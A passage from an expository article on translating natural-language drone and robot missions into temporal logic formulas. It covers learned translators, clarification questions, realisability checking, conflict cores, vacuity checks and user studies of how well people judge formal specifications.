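where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A satisfiable formula is true of at least one trace, and a trivial one is true of all traces or none. For each requirement, the model writes several candidates, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely.

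The reward doesn't depend on the requirement, so F n, which sends the drone into the burn area, earns as much as G ¬n. It's a little surprising, then, that this training raised the share of outputs equivalent in meaning to the reference from 18.2% to 27.8%. The stilted English matters more in Quansah and Bonnah's own comparison, since the share falls to 16.7% without it, but they call the training the largest contribution of any component.

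Their data are much harder than the robot commands above. They include 218,871 requirements from thirteen fields, including aviation, medicine and finance, with formulas nested up to 22 levels deep. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples, translated 15.4% correctly, and GPT-4o translated 14.7%. Both models date from 2024. NL2TL got 6.8% right, though its designers built it for simpler commands.

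About 86% of NeuroNL2LTL's outputs pass the checks, but only about a third of those match the reference. The checks catch 28.4% of the errors, which are formulas that don't parse, contradict themselves or rule nothing out. The other 71.6% pass the checks and look reasonable. When Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of these by hand, 41% applied an operator to too much or too little of the formula, for example by writing (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Another 28% confused similar operators, most often the weak and strong "until", which students and researchers also confuse.

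The stilted English may contribute to the first kind of error. The published rules turn both G(a ∧ b) and (G a) ∧ b into "always, a and b". The software presumably distinguishes the two formulas with brackets, since the repair module can insert and delete brackets, but the model then has to place them correctly.

The module repaired 87.3% of the outputs that had failed a check, but only 18.4% of the repaired formulas matched the reference, compared with 29.1% of those that needed no repair. An interface could reasonably warn the operator whenever the software has repaired a formula.

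Ye and colleagues avoid the main weakness of this reward. They also reward intermediate steps, such as a correct unit conversion, but cap that reward according to whether the final formula is right. Their model therefore can't get much reward for correct steps that lead to a wrong formula.

### Asking when several translations are plausible

All the systems described so far return a formula, however uncertain it is. ConformalNL2LTL, which Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues presented in 2025, uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence into a guarantee, to decide when to ask for help instead. According to English and colleagues in the VLTL-Bench paper, the system treats translation as a series of open-ended questions. It commits to a piece of the formula if its confidence is high enough and otherwise hands over to a person.

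The standard form of conformal prediction starts with N instructions whose correct formulas are known. A language model translates each instruction many times, and the instruction's score is s = 1 − (the share of attempts that gave the right answer), so a high score means that the model had little confidence in the right answer. To be right 90% of the time, the method sorts the scores from smallest to largest and sets q to the one at position (N + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 99 instructions, q is the 90th smallest score.

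For a new instruction, the system keeps every answer that the model gives in at least a share 1 − q of its attempts. If q is 0.75, that threshold is 25%. For "If you see a person, report it", suppose the model writes G(p → F r) in 60% of its attempts, G(p → X r) in 35% and something else in 5%. The system keeps the first two answers, so it asks whether the drone has to report immediately. If the split had been 90% to 10%, the system would have kept only one answer and continued without asking. For a formula built from several pieces, the calibration can use the worst score among the pieces, so the guarantee covers the whole formula.

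The method guarantees that the answers it keeps include the right one at least 90% of the time, on average over instructions. This holds only if new instructions resemble those used for calibration, so a system calibrated on engineers' typed commands offers no such guarantee for instructions from a tired volunteer on a hillside. The method also relies on the model being uncertain when an instruction is ambiguous. A model that tends to read "come back" as one return at the end may give that reading in every attempt, in which case the system never asks the operator what was meant.

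*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for unclear wording directly. It separates vague requirements, which lack information, from ambiguous ones, which have several meanings. A requirement can be vague about time ("report it soon"), numbers ("keep well away from the fire") or conditions. It can be ambiguous because a word such as "it" could refer to two things, or because the sentence has two readings. ClarifySTL deals with vagueness first, asking one question at a time and rechecking the requirement after each answer. It then does the same for ambiguity before writing the STL formula.

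ClarifySTL has GPT-4o write several candidate formulas for an ambiguous requirement, translates them back into English, compares the English versions and asks about the difference. Expert judges found that 94.6% of these questions addressed the actual ambiguity, compared with 67.1% when GPT-4o compared the formulas themselves and 45.6% when Fang and colleagues simply prompted it to ask a question. The questions improved with up to about three candidates. Beyond that, extra candidates helped little, and too many made the questions worse.

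Fang and colleagues trained the detectors on clear requirements that GPT-4o had made vague or ambiguous, for instance by replacing "exceeds 50" with "is high". On held-out examples of this kind, the detectors were right 91.1% of the time for vagueness and 93.1% for ambiguity. Three computer science students with brief training scored 79.3% and 72.0%, and GPT-4o scored 63.4% and 54.9%. The other general-purpose models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were not much better than GPT-4o. Because the detectors were trained and tested on the same kind of alteration, they may be less accurate on vagueness in real requirements.

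On two collections of STL requirements, ClarifySTL's formulas matched 67.1% and 70.7% of the reference symbols, position by position. The best earlier system, KGST, matched 52.8% and 57.2%. On sample traces, ClarifySTL's formulas produced the same result as the reference formulas 82.7% and 84.9% of the time, compared with 70.3% and 73.6% for KGST.

Asking questions doesn't always help. Fang and colleagues also had five general-purpose models ask their own questions before translating. Compared with translating without questions, all five did better on the first collection but worse on the second. Questions about the wrong thing apparently waste time and reduce accuracy.

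A clarified sentence can still produce a wrong formula, as the paper's own example shows. The requirement is that between 10 and 150 seconds, if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2, signal x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. After two questions, it is clear that x₂ must decrease by 0.5 and that the 30 seconds start when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

which gets both points wrong. The G clause stands outside the F clause, so its 30 seconds start at the beginning of the run. If x₁ first passes 0.2 after 100 seconds, the formula restricts x₂ only during the first half-minute. And x₂ < 0.5 requires a low value, not a drop of 0.5.

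Ten graduate students and researchers, all with at least three years' experience of STL, answered the questions. They knew what kind of detail a formula needs, and they had no mission of their own in mind because the requirements came from a dataset. Each requirement took 3.7 rounds on average. If each of the five clauses in M took that many, the volunteer would answer about 18 questions before take-off.

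### Translating on the robot itself

A drone in the hills may have no connection to a data centre, and a large language model won't fit on board. Schön and colleagues therefore replaced text generation with multiple-choice questions. Their translator builds on Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that takes a text, a question and a list of answers, and assigns each answer a probability.

For a robot with a known range of tasks, an engineer writes a list of questions based on specification patterns, such as whether the robot must visit somewhere, where that is, and whether there is a place it must never enter. The translator answers all the questions in one pass, and a simple program joins the matching patterns with "and". For example, "visit street 5 but never enter parking lot 2" becomes F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2.

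Nested formulas don't fit a catalogue, so a second version builds the formula from the outside in, filling every open position with a symbol on each pass. For the reporting clause G(p → F r), it fills in G on the first pass, → on the second, p and F on the third, and r on the fourth. Both versions can produce only grammatical formulas, and the number of passes is capped, so the robot's designers know in advance how long a translation can take.

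Schön and colleagues compared it with other models on three sets of instructions: the 678 robot commands from ConformalNL2LTL, 1,992 sentences whose formulas have structures that don't occur in the training data, and 599 commands for a mine rover. Accuracy means equivalence to the reference formula, and the times are for a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card.

| Translator | Robot commands | New structures | Mine rover |
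|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the same data | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, in the cloud | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra at low effort, in the cloud | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Time, multiple-choice | 0.87 s | 7.47 s | 1.31 s |
| Time, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.24 s | 1.90 s | 6.37 s |

With a catalogue, the translator is faster than the best small language model, uses between a third and a fifth of the energy, and is at least about as accurate. Without a catalogue, it is more accurate but slower, because it needs several passes. None of the 20 small language models that Schön and colleagues tried without special training got more than 57.5% right on any of the three sets.

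The two cloud models had no training on these tasks either, only rules and examples in the prompt. They are the newest models in these studies, yet they still got about one in ten robot commands and a quarter of the new structures wrong. A way to detect when to ask for clarification would be useful with these models as well.

The catalogue sets a ceiling on accuracy. If E means that the catalogue can express the intended formula, then

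P(correct) = P(E) × P(correct given E)

so a translator can never be right more often than its catalogue covers what people ask for. For the robot commands, the catalogue covers 674 of 678 formulas, or 99.4%, although Schön and colleagues had looked at those formulas when they designed it. On the 452 pairs they had not used for design, accuracy was nearly the same, at 79.1%.

A volunteer's requests could easily fall outside the catalogue. For the mine rover, the catalogue has only three deadlines for leaving a blast zone, 30, 60 and 120 seconds, so an operator who asks for 45 seconds can't get a correct formula. The translator will still return a valid formula, because Schön and colleagues designed it to work without asking the user anything. A "none of these" option would be a simple safeguard.

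### What the scores measure

The percentages above come from different tests, and a higher one doesn't necessarily mean a better translator.

| Study | What counts as success | Where the sentences come from |
|---|---|---|
| VLTL-Bench, end to end | Accepting one trace and rejecting another | Software fills in 43 patterns |
| GinSign | Equivalence to the reference, names included | VLTL-Bench |
| NeuroNL2LTL | Equivalence to the reference | Requirements from thirteen fields |
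| ClarifySTL | Share of matching symbols, and agreement on sample traces | Two public collections, built with templates or language models |
| Multiple-choice translator, mine rover | Equivalence to the reference | A language model paraphrases generated commands |

These tests all treat a reference formula as the one right answer, which is reasonable if the sentence is clear. Many of the sentences in VLTL-Bench are clear but unlike ordinary English, because they follow the formula word for word, as in "prop_1 must keep holding until prop_2 holds infinitely often." A perfect score for translating their structure is little evidence of how well a model would handle a vague instruction such as "have a look round the cabins".

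Even these references contain choices that the sentences leave open. One search-and-rescue sentence in VLTL-Bench says that if two things happen in successive steps, a third follows in the step after. Its reference formula starts with "always", a word the sentence doesn't contain. A translator that left it out would be marked wrong, even though it followed the wording exactly. Most people would probably want the "always" here, but the score then depends on guessing a convention.

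The cabin mission has sixteen readings, but a benchmark would list one as correct and count the other fifteen as errors. A translator that had learned which kinds of reading the benchmark counts as correct could score 100% and still give this volunteer the wrong flight, and nothing in the formula would show that other readings were possible.

Sentences from real operators would be a better test, but Schön and colleagues note that human-written instructions are scarce and tied to particular systems. Ye and colleagues had annotators write about 200 requirements without templates, each with its own formula, but the annotators knew they were writing for a translator. To measure how well translations match intent, researchers would have to give people a mission to carry out, let them describe it in their own words, and check whether the resulting flights were what they had in mind.

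## Checking that the mission is consistent and can be carried out

Software can check whether a given reading of the mission allows any flight, though it cannot determine which of the sixteen readings the volunteer had in mind. Formal languages help most clearly here, because people do this check badly. In the warehouse study, a student did not notice that the traffic rules they had drawn left the robot no route for one of its trips. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a team that followed a given STL formula would always win a simple game of capture the flag. Participants could answer that it would, that it might lose, or that no plan could satisfy the formula. They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing, and they tended to approve formulas they should have rejected.

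### Contradictions and missions that depend on luck

Suppose cabin B stands inside the burn area. Formula M requires the drone to visit B and never enter the burn area, so no actual flight can satisfy it. But a program that checks only M won't detect the contradiction, because it treats b and n as unrelated and accepts the sequence a, b, c, h. To detect it, the program also needs the fact from the map that B lies in the burn area, written G(b → n). A coarse map can also produce a false alarm. If the planner divides the hills into cells 100 m wide, and cabin B shares a cell with a strip of burnt ground, the program will report a contradiction even if the drone could safely reach the door.

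Now suppose cabin B is clear of the fire, but the volunteer adds a rule: when the battery is low (l), visit no cabin before going home.

G(l → (¬(a ∨ b ∨ c) U h))

If the battery lasts for the whole round, this rule never applies and the flight a, b, c, h satisfies the mission. If the battery reads low from take-off onwards, the rule forbids the drone from visiting any cabin. The mission is therefore possible, but the drone cannot guarantee that it will complete it.

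The two failures correspond to different questions:

- Is the mission satisfiable? It is if some sequence of events, together with some sequence of moves, satisfies the formula.
- Is it realisable? It is if the drone has a strategy that satisfies the formula for every sequence of events the assumptions allow.

In *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, Raman and Kress-Gazit illustrate the difference between unsatisfiable and unrealisable tasks with a robot that has to patrol a building. The task is unsatisfiable if no door connects two of the rooms, but only unrealisable if a door connects them and someone could close it. The operator may be able to fix the second case by promising that the door will stay open, but no promise about the surroundings can fix the first.

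In *Synthesis for Robots*, Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018) describe formal synthesis as producing either a controller or a proof that the robot cannot do the task. Not every planner can provide this proof. As Tumova and colleagues point out, a search can also fail because the model is too cautious or the method is incomplete. For example, if a planner that samples random motions finds no plan in an hour, one may still exist.

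### Playing against the surroundings

The software decides whether a mission is realisable by using the same game as synthesis, in which the drone plays against its surroundings. *Reactive Synthesis* calls the two sides the "input player" and the "output player". In the cabin mission, the input player controls sightings and the battery, and the output player controls the drone's moves and reports. The input player goes first at each step, so the drone can see the battery reading before it moves. If the output player has a winning strategy, the mission is realisable and that strategy is the controller.

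The software works backwards from lost positions. Take a stricter battery rule, G(l → X h), which requires the drone to be home one step after a low reading, and suppose the drone moves one cell per step:

1. The drone has lost if the battery is low and it is two or more cells from home, because it cannot get back in one step.
2. It has also lost if it is three or more cells away with a good battery. The input player can turn the battery low, and after any single move the drone will still be at least two cells away.
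3. At two cells away with a good battery, it is safe. If the battery turns low, it moves one cell closer and is home at the next step.

Another round adds no lost positions, so the calculation stops. The drone starts at home, which is safe, so it can obey the rule forever by staying within two cells of home. But if cabin A is five cells away, the drone can never go there. Raman and Kress-Gazit call this livelock, which means that the robot always has a legal move but can never reach its goal. Deadlock means that the input player can force the robot into a position with no legal move.

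Solving this game for the whole of LTL can take a huge amount of computation. The usual method first turns the formula into a deterministic automaton, whose size can grow doubly exponentially, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. That is about 4 billion states for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. These are worst cases, and the automaton for M has only nineteen states, but a tool for operators should not stall when a formula happens to produce a very large automaton.

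Many robot tools therefore accept only a part of LTL known as GR(1), short for General Reactivity of rank 1. Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, describe its ingredients. A specification lists assumptions about the surroundings and guarantees that the system must provide. Each can be a condition on the start, a rule that links one step to the next, or a goal that must come true again and again. The recurring goals have the form

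(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

so if every assumption p keeps coming true, every goal q must too. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) designs*, solve such games with effort quadratic in the number of states, counting each operation on a whole set of states as one step. Doubling the number of states then takes about four times the effort. Each new proposition can itself double the number of states, so large missions remain expensive.

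GR(1) cannot directly express "visit cabin A once". Lignos, Raman and colleagues, in *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, solve this by adding a memory proposition, here v, that starts false, becomes true when the robot reaches the cabin and then stays true. The goal becomes GF v, which a single visit satisfies permanently. The operator never sees v, but anyone who reads the generated formula has to know why it is there.

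### What happens when an assumption is false

The volunteer can make the battery rule realisable by adding an assumption, but assuming that the battery is charged again and again (GF ¬l) isn't enough. If the cabins are at least two cells from home, the input player can show a full battery whenever the drone is at home and a low one whenever it is about to reach a cabin. The drone then has to go home, and the same thing happens on every later trip.

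A better assumption is that the battery stays above the limit for at least twelve steps after take-off and after every stop at home. If the drone can reach each cabin within twelve steps, it can visit them one at a time and recharge in between. M allows this, since it accepts the flight a, h, b, h, c, h.

The controller now only has to satisfy "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold", which is true whenever an assumption fails. Suppose the drone's old battery runs low after ten steps, which violates an assumption. From then on, the drone may skip the remaining cabins, fail to report a casualty or fly into the fire, and the proof that it satisfies its specification is still correct.

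Contradictory assumptions are worse, because the surroundings can never satisfy them. In an example from Raman and Kress-Gazit, a robot must visit a porch and also never go there. The specification also assumes that the robot hears a whistle and does not hear it at the same moment. Because of that assumption, synthesis succeeds, but the resulting controller leaves the robot standing where it started. Raman and Kress-Gazit's software warns the user when a controller contains no moves.

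A controller can also win by making an assumption false. For example, one person might write that the warden always answers the radio when the drone is at cabin A, and another that the radio never works there. Flying to A and stopping is then a winning strategy, because one of the two assumptions must fail once the drone arrives, which leaves the drone with no further obligations.

D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues accept in *Robust Degradation and Enhancement of Robot Mission Behaviour in Unpredictable Environments* that simplifying assumptions are inevitable, because no plan can guarantee results without them. Designers can still limit the damage from a false assumption by making the most important prohibitions unconditional. In the planner's model, the drone can stay out of the burn area whatever its battery does, so the prohibition G ¬n should not depend on any assumption about the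 battery.

### Finding the requirements that conflict

Telling an operator with thirty requirements that no controller exists is not much help. Tools therefore look for a core, a small set of requirements that is impossible to meet together but becomes possible if any one of them is removed. A simple method removes the requirements one at a time, checks the rest after each removal, and puts a requirement back only if the mission becomes possible without it.

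For the cabin mission with the battery rule and no assumption about the battery, the method works like this:

| Requirement removed | Is the rest possible to guarantee? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visit A and return | No | Leave it out |
| Visit B and return | No | Leave it out |
| Visit C and return | Yes | Put it back |
| Stay out of the burn area | No | Leave it out |
| Report any sighting | No | Leave it out |
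| Low-battery rule | Yes | Put it back |

The core consists of the visit to C and the battery rule. The volunteer could wrongly conclude that something is wrong with cabin C. But the mission has three cores, one for each cabin, and the method would have found the one for A or B if it had gone through the requirements in a different order. The battery rule is in all three, so it is the only requirement whose removal alone would solve the problem. If cabin B also stood in the burn area, there would be a fourth core without the battery rule, and the volunteer would have to change two requirements.

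Maoz and Shalom developed a faster way to find one core and a way to find them all. They demonstrate both on a specification with nine guarantees for a three-floor lift. The lift must visit every floor again and again but may not go up unless someone has pressed a button. If nobody ever does, it stays at the bottom. The specification has six cores, and the rule about going up is in every one. Most of the specifications they tested had more than one core, so users of a tool that shows only the first may need several rounds of repairs.

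*Spectra* (2019) describes the specification language that Maoz and Shalom built on, along with a tool that highlights the core in the user's text. The tool can also compute a counter-strategy, a plan for the surroundings that defeats every possible controller, and let the user step through it.

Raman and Kress-Gazit turned the counter-strategy into a game that the operator can play. In one example, a robot starts on the deck of a house and has to keep visiting the porch. It may not enter the kitchen when it senses a person or the living room when it senses fire, and it never senses both at once. The only ways from the deck to the porch lead through the kitchen or through the bedroom and living room. The user plays the robot, and the software plays the surroundings:

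1. The robot is on the deck, and a person appears. The kitchen turns black on the map, so the user moves to the bedroom.
2. The person disappears and a fire starts. The living room turns black, so the user goes back to the deck.
3. The fire goes out and a person appears again.

After a few rounds, the user can see why the robot never reaches the porch, and that a real fire is unlikely to behave like this. An unrealisable mission may still succeed almost every time, and the game helps the user decide whether the scenario is worth worrying about. Here, the mission would become realisable under the assumption that moments with neither a person nor a fire keep occurring.

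In another of their examples, a robot plays hide-and-seek, and the rules fail because they don't state that it finds people only when it is looking for them. The writer presumably thought this too obvious to mention. The software defeats the robot by letting it "find" the other player while it is still counting. The rules then require the robot to hide and to count at the same time, which they also forbid.

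### Answering in the operator's words

A core made of formulas is little use to someone who gave instructions in English. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) presents a system that accepts instructions in plain language and explains in plain language why a task is impossible. The later paper by Lignos and colleagues extends the system to missions that are possible but unrealisable.

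The system uses a tree to record how each sentence became a formula. The user's sentence is at the top, simpler statements such as "visit lounge" are in the middle, and the formulas are at the bottom. If a task is impossible whatever happens, the system writes out the first few steps as a formula without temporal operators and passes it to a standard solver. The solver returns a small set of conflicting pieces, and the system follows the tree back up to the sentences they came from.

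In a hospital example, a robot receives four instructions: don't use the camera in restricted areas, avoid the lounge, start in the central hall and always keep the camera on. The system lists all four as part of the conflict, although only the first and last seem to be the problem, since the hall is restricted. The full list shows the operator two possible repairs that are easy to overlook. If the robot could start in the closet, where cameras are allowed, it could stay there. If it could enter the lounge, which is also unrestricted, it could switch on the camera as it moved in from the hall.

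When several goals are impossible, the system explains only one at a time. If the robot must take meals to six patients but may not enter public rooms, the system explains why the robot cannot reach the first patient's room and does not mention the others. The system also finds only logical conflicts, so it cannot explain that a robot is too wide for a door or that a drone is too light for the wind.

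Lignos and colleagues tested how well the system interpreted people's commands. Fourteen participants directed a simulated robot through a building to find and defuse bombs, without being told which words the system recognized. All completed the task, and the system correctly interpreted 94.1% of 559 commands. This total excludes 69 others, such as jokes, typing errors and orders the robot could not carry out. When the system could not interpret a command, it identified the problem word, and participants rephrased the command. But no participant was given an impossible mission to repair, so the study provides no evidence that the explanations of conflicts help. Testing that would require measuring whether operators find a repair they are happy with, and how long it takes them.

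### Repairing the mission or breaking a rule

Tumova and colleagues list several options for when no controller can satisfy the specification. The software can revise the specification, add assumptions, extend the robot's skills or look for the plan that violates the specification least. These methods can be used before the first flight, whereas MissionLab's repair aid starts from a recorded failure.

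If cabin B is in the burn area, revising the specification could mean leaving out the visit. Raman and Kress-Gazit describe a method by Fainekos that removes unreachable places from a formula, which would turn F(b ∧ F h) into F h. The drone would then come home without trying to visit B. It might be better to add a new skill, such as using a zoom lens to check the cabin from outside the burn area, which is probably all the volunteer wanted.

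Software can also propose assumptions, and the robot in the 2017 study of specification repair asked its user to confirm each one. Confirmation matters because the easiest assumption is often unrealistic. For example, assuming that "the battery is never low" stops the battery rule from causing problems, and a volunteer in a hurry may agree to it.

Least-violation planning keeps the specification but allows the robot to break part of it. One approach gives each violation a penalty and minimises the total. Suppose each step in the burn area has a penalty of 10 and each missed cabin has a penalty of 25. If the drone needs three steps inside the burn area to visit cabin B, entering adds 30 and skipping the cabin adds 25, so it skips the cabin. If a new map shows that two steps are enough, entering adds only 20, so the drone enters the burn area to visit the cabin.

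A strict ranking prevents this. The planner first minimises violations of the most important rule, then uses the next rule to choose among the remaining plans, and so on. If staying out of the burn area comes first, the drone will never enter it to make a visit it would otherwise miss, however short the detour. But a strict ranking also prevents sensible trade-offs. The same drone will not cross a metre of cold ash to reach an injured person. The factory study by Wilde and colleagues suggests that operators would accept breaking some rules for a large enough benefit, while other rules may need to be absolute.

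A robot that breaks a rule or refuses an instruction should be able to explain why. In a 2020 talk, Kasenberg described a robot in a shop whose user asks why it did not leave with a watch. The robot answers that it could only have done so by stealing the watch, which would have broken a more important rule. In the cabin mission, the drone could similarly tell the volunteer before take-off that it will skip cabin B because of the fire, so that someone could check the cabin on foot.

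### Requirements that make no difference

A mission can also be so easy to satisfy that the planner finds a plan straight away, and the operator has no reason to suspect a mistake. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) look for such mistakes with three automatic checks, which they applied to 87 specifications from a study of ViSpec, the graphical editor for formulas with time limits. The participants were 20 people at a university with little or no experience of requirements, most with an engineering background, and 10 people from industry who had worked with requirements before.

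| Check | What it finds | Specifications flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A formula that every run satisfies, or none | 5 of 87 |
| Redundancy | A requirement that the others already imply | 9 of the remaining 82 |
| Vacuity | A part of the formula that has no effect | 5 of the remaining 73 |

In one task, a car had to go over 100 at some point in the first 30 seconds and stay above 100 for 20 seconds. With v for "the speed is above 100", one user's specification was

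F[0,30](v → G[0,20] v)

which is true of every possible run. If the speed is ever 100 or less in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment and the formula holds. If the speed is never that low, the car has been above 100 for the first 20 seconds, and the formula holds again. Even a parked car satisfies it. The correct formula is F[0,30] G[0,20] v.

Dokhanchi and colleagues wondered whether the graphical editor had caused such errors, so they started an online survey in which people who already knew temporal logic translated English requirements by hand. One respondent with a background in formal logic gave the same formula, which shows that the mistake can occur without the editor. The survey was still running, and they report no error rates.

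To check for redundancy, the software negates one requirement and combines it with all the others. If the result is unsatisfiable, the others already imply that requirement. Another user translated the same sentence about the car as F[0,30] v ∧ F[0,20] v. The first half is redundant, because a car that goes over 100 within 20 seconds also does so within 30. Deleting it would simplify the formula but leave the real mistake, which is that the formula doesn't require the car to stay above 100. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore return the formula to the user instead of correcting it automatically.

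To check for vacuity, the software replaces one basic statement at a time with "false" and checks whether the original formula still implies the new one. Suppose the volunteer drops the request to visit cabin B, which is in the burn area, but keeps the rule "if you are at B, take a photo". The drone can never be at B, so replacing "take a photo" with "false" changes nothing, and the volunteer may be expecting a photo that the drone will never take.

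The software must also account for how measurements are related. A drone that stays 50 m from the fire also stays 30 m away, so requiring both is redundant, but a program that treats the two distances as unrelated propositions will miss this. Dokhanchi and colleagues split overlapping ranges into separate ones, here "over 50 m" and "between 30 and 50 m". Most of the examples they list took between 7 seconds and about two minutes to check, but one took 11 hours, which is too long for a volunteer waiting to launch. For some formulas, the check can ignore the time limits, which makes it roughly 30 to 300 times faster.

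The other 68 specifications passed all three checks, though they may still not say what their authors meant.

Some requirements have no effect only because the tests never trigger them. The rule G(p → F r) is sensible, but if nobody appears in any of 2,000 simulated flights, every flight satisfies it without testing whether the drone reports. Dokhanchi and colleagues found this problem in tests of a simulated automatic gearbox. One requirement was that after shifting into first gear, the car must stay in it for 2.5 seconds. In 1,994 of 2,000 runs, the car never shifted into first gear during the period the rule covered, so only six runs tested it.

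Another gearbox requirement contains a mistake of the kind the paper warns about. The English version requires the car to exceed a speed of 80 within 10 seconds and the engine speed to stay below 4,500 from then on. The printed formula joins the two halves with "if … then" instead of "and", so any car that starts at less than 80 satisfies it immediately, whatever its engine does later. The three checks on the formula would not catch this, because a car that starts fast enough could still violate it. However, the car never reached 80 in the first 10 seconds in 1,996 of the 2,000 test runs, which is a clue to the mistake.

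## Checking that the specification says what the operator meant

A mission specification can be consistent, achievable and free of redundant clauses and still not describe what the operator wanted. Software can't check this alone, because the operator's intention may not be written down anywhere else, so a person has to compare the specification with that intention. Experiments so far give little evidence that people can do this by reading a formal specification, though researchers who work with such specifications often say they can.

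### Why formulas are supposed to be readable

Every symbol in a formula has a defined meaning, so anyone who knows the definitions can put the formula into words. For example, G ¬n means that the drone is never in the burn area, whoever reads it. A neural network that steered the same drone would contain a huge number of values, and nearly all of them would be meaningless on their own.

Recent papers still make this claim. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes temporal logics as compact and interpretable but adds that non-experts make mistakes when writing formulas in them. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot planner that works from translated instructions. The planner's guarantee holds only if the formula and the map of places are right, and the approach relies on inspection of both to establish that they express the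 user's task.

Siu and colleagues print an example of what a reader may have to inspect, a formula that software had learned from data:

(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃), where φ₁ = G[470,491](z < 1.69), φ₂ = G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31) and φ₃ = F[473,491](y < 10.54)

In words, either z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491 and v_y is at least 3.31 from 473 to 490, or z doesn't stay below 1.69 and y drops below 10.54 at some point between 473 and 491. This translation is exact, but most people would still need a while to work out what the system may do.

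Siu and colleagues also looked for evidence behind such claims. They searched an index of research papers from 2012 to 2022 for "temporal logic" together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 papers found, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science in support, but none built that research into its method. None of the 25 tested the claim by having people other than its authors interpret a specification. The keyword search could have missed user studies that use other words.

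### Does this plan always win?

The same team then ran the capture-the-flag experiment. The blue team wins if it takes a flag back to its home region without being caught by a red player, and the red players never move. Each question showed a starting position and an STL specification for blue. Participants had three choices. They could call the specification valid, meaning that blue wins with every plan that satisfies it, invalid because no plan satisfies it, or invalid because blue could satisfy it and still lose.

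Suppose the specification requires blue to reach the flag within 20 steps and to stay two squares away from red. This specification is invalid because blue can satisfy it without winning, by reaching the flag and stopping there.

Most of the 62 participants were volunteers from the general public, and the team also recruited specialists from formal methods research groups. After a tutorial with practice questions, each participant judged 30 specifications and earned a bonus for every right answer. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols. Ho Chit Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

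Participants got an average of 13.6 out of 30 right, or 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The score may slightly understate what people noticed, because a participant who spotted a fault but chose the wrong reason for it presumably got no credit. Still, the errors were mostly in the dangerous direction, since participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose.

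Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees, in which the reader follows branches from one condition to the next. They liked the English best, but the notation made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem.

Participants who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and some of them did badly. The 13 who rated themselves as familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. A team that rechecks only the specifications its expert feels unsure about would therefore miss many of the faulty ones.

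Siu and colleagues call the tendency to approve an affirmation bias and suggest two possible causes. One is that people process negative information more slowly and tend to avoid the effort. The other is that they look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. To see whether the bias appears elsewhere, the team reanalysed the trace questions from the 2022 LTL study by Greenman and colleagues. Those participants were right significantly more often than wrong, except when students in the last round saw a trace that did not satisfy the formula. This exception is consistent with the bias, but it is weak evidence because a non-significant result could easily arise with only 11 students in the round.

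People checking AI agents' work can make a similar mistake. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), six of twelve participants said they had accepted an incorrect result because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

### Drawing the runs first

If people approve a specification after picturing one good plan, making them draw several might help. Isabelle Hurley, with Siu and colleagues, tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024). In the new game, the blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications, answering either that blue always wins or that blue can lose.

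One group only answered whether each specification was valid. Two other groups also had to support each answer by drawing runs on the map. They drew three winning runs if they answered that the specification was valid, or one losing run if they answered that it was invalid. For one of these two groups, software checked every run and rejected any that broke the specification.

Of the 55 participants, four thought aloud and were left out of the main comparison. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight who had given up, based mainly on how little time they had spent.

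| Group | Started | Gave up | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered only | 17 | 4 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs, with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% | 40 minutes |

The three scores do not differ significantly, although drawing took about twice as long. But only 13 to 15 people were left in each group, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Based on a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, drawing with feedback could have lowered scores by as much as 6 percentage points or raised them by as much as 16.

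The scores exclude people who gave up, but an operator who gives up in practice still has to launch the drone, so the scores probably overstate how well all three groups did. They may overstate the first group's performance most, because it lost four people and the feedback group lost one. Feedback may have kept people working on the task. Only one person in the feedback group complained of confusion or frustration, compared with five who only answered and eight who drew runs without feedback.

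It would be a mistake to conclude that accuracy rose from 45% in 2023 to 65% in 2024. Guessing gives 33% with three answers and 50% with two. One way to allow for this is to rescale the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

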